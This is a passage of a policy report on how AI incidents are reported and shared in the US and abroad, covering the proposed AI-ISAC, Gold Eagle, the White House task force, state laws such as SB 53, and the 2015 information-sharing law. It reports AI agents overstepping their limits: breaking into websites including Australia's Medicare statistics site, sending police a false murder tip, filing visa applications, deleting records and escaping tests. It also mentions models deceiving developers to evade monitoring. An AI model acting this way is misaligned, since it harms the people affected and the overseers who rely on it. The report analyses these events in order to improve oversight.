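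| OECD monitor, a public website | Nobody; software collects news articles | Incidents and hazards in the news | Everyone | Counts and trends | The OECD | Yes |

### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and brief federal agencies. The agencies could then warn banks or power companies about new phishing methods, malware that acts on its own, or flaws in AI models.

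On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a draft memo on the center was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. By early December, more than 16 months after proposing the center, the government had apparently not launched it. By comparison, the EI-ISAC opened 13 months after election systems were designated critical infrastructure.

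The technology industry already has an ISAC, the IT-ISAC, which thinks a new one is unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues mainly that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built a separate center for phishing or any other tool. The government can give any intelligence it has about AI threats to the existing centers today. They already discuss such threats with their members and with one another, and each knows how an attack would affect its own industry.

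The IT-ISAC has a stake in the question, because a new center might compete with it for members, but the argument works well for misuse reports. A bank that receives a phishing email needs to know the sender's address, and the banking ISAC can pass that on whether a person or a model wrote the text. The argument is weaker for incidents without an attacker, such as an agent that strays into a government website. It is also weaker for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because a hospital or electricity ISAC is badly placed to warn the other developers. The administration's plan may also leave out incidents without an attacker, because it too describes the AI-ISAC's subject as security threats.

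Andersen came closest to answering this in February. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he said the government did not want to create something too similar to what companies already had, and that the important thing was to balance government and industry leadership. He also wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later feel they needed "a separate, parallel group", but more than 120 technology organizations proposed one six months later.

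Some people want to start by having the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, as it did elections in 2017. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urged the government to do this and make CISA the lead agency for AI. The designation would give AI companies access to a range of federal services, as it did for election offices.

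### CISA's playbook

Companies could already report attacks to the government without a new center. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is the part of CISA that works with companies on shared threats.

CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises in 2024 with companies and other agencies. In June the participants discussed how an attack on an AI system would differ from an ordinary hack. In September they tested a draft by simulating an attack on AI in the financial industry.

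The playbook gives companies checklists of what to report, such as how they noticed the attack, which AI system it affected and what traces the attacker left. Sharing is voluntary, and companies can use Traffic Light Protocol labels to limit how far a report is shared. CISA's staff check each report, compare it with others and warn the organizations that need to act. This closely resembles the EI-ISAC's process, with CISA doing the work that CIS did for election offices. But the playbook covers cybersecurity, so it has no obvious place for something like the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

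The larger problem is that reports need people to answer them, and CISA began losing staff soon after it published the playbook. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said that many experienced employees remained, but that the cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The administration had also ended the advisory framework that infrastructure companies had used to work with the government since 2006, and CISA was still developing a replacement in February 2026.

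### Gold Eagle

By mid-2026, AI models were finding software flaws faster than people could check and fix them. Much of the world's infrastructure depends on open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Volunteers maintain a lot of it, and they complained about the huge number of AI-written bug reports they received, some of which were surprisingly accurate.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury secretary to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The clearinghouse was meant to keep teams from searching the same software twice, confirm the flaws they found and help distribute patches in order of urgency. The White House announced it on July 14 under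 the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA.

Anyone can send Gold Eagle a report through VINCE, an online system that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates with the government. The institute plans to use AI and other automation to analyze and rank the reports. The most important reports then go to its CERT Coordination Center. Analysts there contact the software's maker and arrange coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the process CISA used for Georgia's voting machines. Once a patch exists, Gold Eagle can tell critical infrastructure operators that they need it.

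Like CISA in Georgia, Gold Eagle cannot make anyone fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that at launch the administration had not explained who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle also had no announced budget of its own. Muncaster's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (2026) reported that it would use existing federal powers and resources.

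A month later, most of the security specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive were doubtful about the design. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consulting firm Luta Security and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, said the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also pointed out that Gold Eagle can only prevent duplicate searches by its participants. Other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to the software's maker.

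Moussouris's most serious objection was that VINCE would hold a large collection of unfixed flaws, and criminals or foreign governments could get all of them by breaking into one system. The EI-ISAC faced less of this risk because most of what it stored described past attacks.

The specialists also disliked the choice of the Treasury Department. It may have been chosen because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws. Moussouris said researchers and software makers had trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and had working relationships with CISA, but had no such history with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, thought the government should restaff CISA instead. He also saw no need for a federal clearinghouse, because he thought companies were already doing the job well.

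Stamos had a point, since industry had started at least three similar projects within a few months. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, runs Akrites with help from Anthropic and Microsoft. The security company Chainguard runs Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, hoped the projects and Gold Eagle would cooperate, but expected that anyone who found a flaw would need a flowchart to know whom to tell and in what order.

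Even so, Lorenc thought the government could help by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can help a volunteer with 50 bug reports decide which to fix first. Speed matters because attackers began using flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available, the security company Mandiant said in March. At a security conference in August, Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization," according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's client alert.

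All of this depends on companies contributing what they find. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, former federal security official Shane Barney said that getting them to do so could be one of the biggest challenges. Anthropic has said it will take part, but the administration had not named the participating companies at launch. Moussouris also urged the Treasury to record a baseline immediately, a step nobody took for the EI-ISAC, because otherwise nobody would ever know whether Gold Eagle had helped.

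Gold Eagle would help with only a few of the AI reports in question. It could accept a report of the ordinary software flaw that Varonis found in Google's chatbot service. Jailbreaks fit poorly because Gold Eagle exists to distribute patches, and jailbreaks often have no complete patch. A break-in by an agent fits only if the agent got in through a flaw in widely used software, and even then Gold Eagle would address the flaw, not the agent's behavior.

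### The White House accord and task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models, including for unauthorized hacking, and have an internal team test whether the monitoring works. An outside auditor should also test the monitoring, and a committee of independent board members should receive all the findings and make sure the company fixes the problems.

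The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Its four layers might uncover more incidents. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in while preparing records for METR. But under the accord, the findings go to the company's own board, not to the victim or to other developers with the same problem.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites, including submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification"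 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

At that point, companies had no special channel for making these disclosures. At the task force's first formal meeting, on October 15, Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, took on designing one. It is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. According to a White House account, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

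On November 12 the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks against them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On December 3 it agreed with the six companies that they would hire outside auditors by December 31 and that the board committees would meet by January 31, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The companies must also publish a process for preventing models from getting into other systems unexpectedly by the end of December. None of the reported deadlines is for Michael's reporting system. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

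If Michael's system works as described, the government will hear about incidents sooner, but it is less clear who else will. Michael could pass a report to the victim and, without naming the company, to other developers, much as the EI-ISAC did for election offices. He could also keep it within the government, as DHS largely did with its findings about Russian hackers in 2016 and 2017. The White House has not publicly settled who will receive the reports, which matters more to a victim than how quickly the government finds out.

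Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might let AI companies create a self-regulatory organization to set safety and security standards. That organization could also circulate incident reports, though a company may be reluctant to admit a mistake to competitors who write its rules.

### Where is CISA?

Trump gave the task force the job of coordinating the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators and AI companies. That had been CISA's work, but the agency was "nowhere to be seen" when he announced the task force (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). Little had changed four weeks later. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*,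 2026).

The experts' concern is plausible. CISA's field advisers would probably know whom to call at a water utility after an AI agent got into its network. An official in Washington who has never dealt with the utility could end up writing to a general inbox, as OpenAI did in Australia.

CISA contributes to two government AI efforts that it does not lead. It helps run Gold Eagle. On October 16, it also joined the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents while a model is in training, as Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

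### Sharing among companies

The largest developers have a private information-sharing arrangement that predates the government's plans. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts at misuse, and worrying new capabilities. A developer that finds a jailbreak likely to work on its competitors' models can share it with them under the agreement, and each company decides how to respond.

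The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies share, but events in 2026 suggest some limits. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for break-ins, though Anthropic may have received further details privately. In September, OpenAI said the industry had no agreed rules for reporting misalignment. The forum's agreement was 18 months old by then, so it evidently had not settled when a company must tell others that its agents have misbehaved. The members that signed it did not include xAI, any Chinese developer, or the many smaller companies that build products on other companies' models.

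On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, Nvidia's group of more than 120 technology organizations, proposed a broader scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), organizations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would promptly notify anyone affected. Analysts would examine the whole system behind each failure, including the model, the tools it could use and the people supervising it. They would then publish lessons, tests and recommended settings for others to adopt.

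Unlike the government's plans, SAFE's draft would explicitly provide for notifying victims, and it would apply equally to models that companies run themselves and models that anyone can download. No single company could control its findings. But in August it was only a proposal, with an open request for help writing the guidelines. Its backers had not yet decided who would pay and who would investigate.

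SAFE might help most with near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that an agent which "probes a boundary and fails" never makes the news, although others running similar systems need to know about its behavior. A company has little reason to announce such an event, and a confidential exchange would make it easier to admit. As with the EI-ISAC, though, outsiders would have to rely on the organizers' account of how well it works.

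MITRE, the nonprofit that reviewed Georgia's voting machines for Dominion, runs a smaller service that, like the IT-ISAC, concentrates on attackers. In April 2025 it opened a website where companies can confidentially report malicious acts such as tampering with a model, feeding it harmful data or cloning someone's voice, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

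### Why news databases come too late

Two public collections hold far more incidents than any of these bodies has disclosed. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, whose founder wanted to copy the way aviation learns from accidents. He thought AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of them. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review it and give it a number. They added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, reaching number 1,618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

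The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a mostly automated monitor of AI incidents. Its software searches a commercial collection of news articles and groups those that describe the same event. By early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. One of the latest was a lawsuit in which a Dutch company accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on the company's product database. That entry would interest anyone studying the harms people blame on AI, but a security team could not act on it.

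Neither collection can give early warning, because an event has to become news before it is recorded. Someone must notice the harm, realize that AI was involved and tell a reporter or the public. A database that relied on the press could not have recorded Claude's false murder tip for nearly three months, however fast its editors worked, and by then every developer could read about it in the newspaper.

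News articles also tend to leave out details a defender needs, such as the attacker's IP addresses or the exact settings that let an agent escape. Many incidents never make the news. Companies may fix a failure without telling anyone, and reporters have little reason to write about an agent that tried to break into something and failed.

Incident counts are poor evidence of whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because they also depend on how many reporters cover AI. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The databases are better suited to work that isn't urgent. For example, a hospital choosing a transcription tool can look up how similar tools have failed, and researchers can check companies' other disclosures against the entries.

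In December 2025 the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, called for a national database to which companies would report incidents directly. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) compared the proposed database with federal systems for tracking aviation accidents and faulty medical devices. Companies could report incidents without waiting for a news story, but someone would still have to read each report when it arrived and warn the people at risk.

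### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on U.S. stock exchanges already have to report important events to investors, so their filings could be a source of information about AI incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, independent researchers Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this. Of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026, they found 307 that involved a U.S. company with listed shares. These incidents involved 21 companies, with Alphabet, Google's parent, accounting for 86 and Meta for 81.

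For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the company's most specific statement about it.

| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
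| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language matched both the kind of technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few incidents that companies described mostly had financial or legal consequences, such as a reported impact of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business.

To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed, and found none. They also looked at whether companies disclosed severe incidents more often. Companies made a specific or legal disclosure for two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, which is too few to conclude much from the comparison.

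These results do not show that the companies broke the law. They have to tell investors about events that matter to a reasonable investor, and a chatbot's harmful answer may cost Alphabet almost nothing. The sample was drawn from incidents that had become public, so it cannot show how many others a company kept to itself. The researchers also had to leave out privately owned companies, so the study cannot show how OpenAI would have reported its agents' break-ins to shareholders. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so a later study may be able to include it.

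The study does show that another developer could not use filings to track incidents, since it would have found only four of the 307. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI incidents a separate item in the form that companies use for urgent news, where they already have four days to report serious cyberattacks. The change would help investors, but the filing would be public, so a company could not safely describe a flaw it had not yet fixed.

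## What do law and jurisdiction allow?

Election offices shared information voluntarily because the federal government could not require it. The Constitution leaves most of the work of running elections to the states, so DHS had to rely on persuasion. DHS at least knew whom to persuade, because a secretary of state could speak for the state's own systems, help write the council's charter or, like Adrian Fontes in Arizona, refuse to call CISA.

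AI developers are private companies, and governments can order them to report incidents. But their products are used across borders, and no single government has authority over everyone involved in an incident. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, built the agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics website, and an Australian agency had to fix the site. An American law could have required OpenAI to tell American officials, who would then have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

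### Who has to report what

No federal law clearly requires American companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its permitted environment, as Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30, 2026. The duty comes mostly from state laws, of which California's SB 53 already applies. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 and essentially the same definition of an incident.

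| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same | State officials, with a new office called DIGIT to monitor incidents | 72 hours | No |
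| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same | State officials | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Yes |

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A developer must report that it lost control of a model, or that someone stole or tampered with one, only if this caused "death or bodily injury". It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

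As far as anyone knows, the Medicare intrusion met none of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. The agent got past Services Australia's controls, but the deception clause is about a developer's own controls. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' standard.

A broader definition would have helped only partly. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by August 12, so New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on August 15 and California's 15-day deadline on August 27. Either would have required a report well before OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, but the report would have gone to a state government. California's emergency office will publish an anonymized summary once a year of the reports it receives, which would not be useful as a warning.

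Legislators had reasons to set a high threshold for reporting. A state office that received every case of an agent visiting the wrong web page would need a large staff to find the few that mattered. But with a high threshold, the office learns of a dangerous behavior only after it has hurt someone, even though reports of earlier near misses could have helped other developers.

The state laws also leave out many organizations with something to report. The RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias and Zhang object that these criteria cannot account for agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where it is deployed, and which tools it can use. They point out that Muse, an agent system Meta released in September 2026, quickly reached more than four million users. A business that gives such an agent access to its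 files may have the only record of what went wrong, but the duty to report falls on the developer. Matias and Zhang add that the act gives some organizations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they propose making reports less burdensome to file.

A separate 2022 federal law will require certain organizations to tell the government when they suffer a cyberattack or pay a ransom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, and the White House has been reviewing it since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company might have to report the break-in, but the agent's developer would not have to explain it.

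### The EU inquiry and Australia's response

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the break-in arguably led to none of these. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers like OpenAI, published in 2025, is clearer and calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

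OpenAI reported a doubtful case and then faced an investigation, which could discourage other companies from reporting when they are unsure whether the law applies. But accepting an incomplete report would have taught companies that a few vague paragraphs are enough. Unlike METR's investigators, the AI Office can also demand documents from outside the week that OpenAI defined as the incident.

Australia had fewer AI rules to draw on, because its government had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws instead of writing separate, mandatory rules for AI. After the Medicare intrusion, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. A new Australian law could require a foreign developer that does business in the country to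 notify Australian victims, which no American state law does. It would be harder to enforce against a developer with no Australian business, and harder still if nobody knew whose model had caused the damage.

### Federal bills against state laws

Congress could pass a law overriding the American states' reporting rules. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

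In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would override some state laws, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the override wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Neither bill had become law by the end of November.

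From January, a developer may have to report one serious incident to three states, on two different deadlines, as well as to the EU. Companies have a fair complaint about this, since a single federal report would be simpler. A federal agency could also contact a foreign government more easily than California's emergency office could. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with a federal duty, no American law would clearly require a report.

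### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Because the mandatory rules cover so few events, most useful reports will be voluntary, and company lawyers tend to be wary of voluntary reporting. According to Lawfare, before 2015 general counsels in almost every industry warned that sharing threat information could lead to lawsuits and antitrust claims. These warnings discouraged companies from sharing even where the legal risk was not real.

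*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, gives an example of the harm that can follow when a warning isn't shared. In May 2000, an information-sharing group for the financial industry learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert federal agencies. The virus went on to reach an estimated 10 percent of devices connected to the internet. It is not clear that fear of lawsuits was the reason the group did not alert the agencies.

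Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA. The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as a hostile internet address or a description of how an attacker got in, and of defensive measures against them. Its main protections, as set out in the U.S. Code, are as follows:

- **Lawsuits.** A court must promptly dismiss a suit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the law prescribes.
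- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators, and help one another prevent or investigate an attack, without violating antitrust law.
- **Public records.** Federal, state and local officials must withhold indicators from anyone who requests government records.
- **Regulation.** Governments may not use an indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, though it can inform new cybersecurity rules.

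The first protection covers only the act of sharing, not the event. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could not sue the developer for warning other hospitals, but it could still sue over the break-in. Criminal charges are less likely because the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and Fischer and Presta argue that no party is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

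A company generally has to use a system run by DHS to be protected from lawsuits when it sends an indicator to the federal government electronically. The president may designate a second agency, but not the Department of Defense. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is designing the White House task force's reporting system. If companies had to send their reports to the Pentagon, they might not get this protection.

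Every protection depends on what counts as an indicator. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that could lead to "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a computer system or its data, such as stealing information, changing it or taking the system offline. A security control is a safeguard against such efforts. These definitions don't require a human attacker, so a report about an agent can qualify. The readings below are plausible, but lawyers could dispute several of them.

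| What a company wants to share | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How its agent broke into a website | Probably | The agent defeated a control that protected data |
| Wording that makes an AI assistant leak a user's emails | Probably | It exposes private data |
| Wording that makes a model give instructions for a weapon | Doubtful | The safeguard protects people, not a computer system |
| How an AI assistant deleted voter records it was allowed to edit | Unclear | Data was lost, but the office had given the assistant access |
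| How Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip | Doubtful | Claude used a public form and got past no control |
| How a rival copied a model by asking it huge numbers of questions | Unclear | The rival may only have broken the terms of service |

A report that falls outside the definition loses all of the protections, because each applies only to indicators and defensive measures. The company might then have to worry about a lawsuit, an antitrust claim and a reporter's public records request, even though the report would help others. The election network had a similar weakness, since the bomb-threat email that Votebeat obtained through a public records request probably did not count as an indicator.

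Misuse reports raise two further problems. A company has to remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat, which takes work when the evidence is a customer's private conversation with a model. The definition also leaves out actions that the First Amendment protects, so a report about phishing emails would get protection but a report about an American's political posts would not.

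The 2015 law is weakest when a company needs to warn a foreign government. It authorizes companies to share information with the federal government and with "non-Federal entities", but the latter term excludes foreign powers, which under American law include any part of a foreign government. OpenAI's email to Services Australia therefore probably had no protection, even though the law covers events like the agent's intrusion. A company could instead ask DHS to warn the Australians, but that adds a step when the victim needs to be warned quickly.

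Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the law's definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He would still update them to include distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. A CNAS article that Daniel co-wrote reports that companies are unsure which AI issues the law covers and that DHS's latest guidance, from November 2025, does not mention AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts whom GAO consulted for a November 2026 report also named uncertainty about liability as a major reason for not sharing information about AI tools.

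Doubt about whether a report is protected is enough for a company's lawyer to advise against sending it. That doubt does the most harm when the event would otherwise stay secret.

### Six days from expiry

On December 5, 2026, the 2015 law was in force but due to expire on December 11. Congress passed it for ten years, and it then lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026. The second renewal lasted until September 30, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. A temporary funding bill then extended the law to December 11, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

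Companies may still share information when the law lapses, but its protections do not cover new activity. The flow of threat information seems to have fallen far less than the 80 to 90 percent that a congressional staffer had estimated it might. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. But neither lapse lasted long, and companies that already exchanged information had contracts and habits they could rely on.

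Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. An AI center would have to recruit organizations like these. A bank that has belonged to its industry's center for 20 years can get through a six-week gap in legal protection, but a small AI developer's lawyer will be reluctant to approve a new agreement when that protection may disappear within days.

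The dispute over social media is holding up a longer renewal. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wants any long-term extension to bar officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed renewing the law through September 2035 without changes and accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials. Trump's cybersecurity officials also want a straightforward extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

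Paul's worry about pressure on companies is serious, and a sharing law could address it. But companies do not need the 2015 law to delete a user's post, and letting the law lapse would mainly hurt the exchange of information about hostile addresses and software flaws.

The House's version of the annual defense bill, passed on July 22, includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate's version does not. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension, arguing that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. A ten-year renewal of the existing text would end the lapses but not resolve the doubts about AI. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal, to give Congress time to update the definitions.

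### Closed meetings and ANCHOR-CI

Companies also want to talk to officials in private. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and keep open records. Few companies would discuss an unfixed flaw under those conditions. For almost 20 years, they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The secretary of homeland security had exempted it from the act "in recognition of the sensitive nature of the subject matter" (CISA, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*, 2023).

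The Trump administration ended the council through a notice dated March 12, 2025, and CISA's *Federal Register* (2023) page is now marked out of date because of it. The companies could still phone CISA, but they had lost the legal basis for meeting officials privately as a group. Many felt blindsided, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

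DHS announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), on July 1, 2026, almost 16 months later. *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the official notice, describes an advisory body of sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that make recommendations to the secretary through CISA's director. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI and appoints its members.

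The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The old council's charter contained the same exemption, so the notice restores a protection that companies had before 2025. CyberScoop nonetheless presents the exemption as a key difference from the old council.

AI developers do not have their own sector, because the government has not designated AI as critical infrastructure. They might still join one of the cross-sector councils, which will deal with emerging threats such as newly discovered software flaws. Council meetings would be a good place to discuss how AI agents escape from tests, but they would be less suited to urgent warnings, because an advisory council meets to make recommendations and a victim needs an immediate response.

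The exemption lets a council meet in private, but it does not by itself keep documents secret. A developer that gives officials a written account of an incident still needs the 2015 law or another exception to keep that account from anyone who requests public records. Because one secretary created the exemption by notice, another could end it the same way, as happened in 2025.

### The FTC's subpoenas

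A company that shares an incident report may also worry about its regulators. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had begun the investigation that summer. The FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported.

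The 2015 law would help these companies only a little. Suppose Anthropic sent DHS a technical description of how Claude had broken into a company's network. Federal agencies may use such a description for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, which includes preventing deaths and prosecuting identity theft but not building a consumer protection case. But the law does not limit a company's "legally compelled participation in a Federal investigation". The FTC could therefore demand the original logs and emails from Anthropic, and the company could not refuse on the ground that it had already sent DHS a description.

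That rule is reasonable, because otherwise a company could put evidence of wrongdoing out of reach by sending it to an information-sharing center. But the detailed internal investigations that other developers most need to read about also create the documents a regulator will ask for, so a cautious lawyer may advise the company to write less down.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that an investigation does not completely silence companies. OpenAI published its account of the Australian incidents on September 28 and Anthropic disclosed its models' actions on government websites on October 9, when the FTC's inquiry was already under way. The companies were under pressure to speak because the Australian prime minister was complaining in public and some of the websites belonged to the U.S. government. Outsiders cannot put the same pressure on a company over a near miss they have never heard of.

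The administration's task force wants AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, while the FTC is collecting evidence about incidents for a possible case against the companies. If the task force promised not to use disclosures against them, that promise would not bind the FTC unless it had some legal force. Election officials had a similar problem in 2026, when the Justice Department's lawsuits over voter rolls made them warier of sharing information with DHS.

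### The proposal to China

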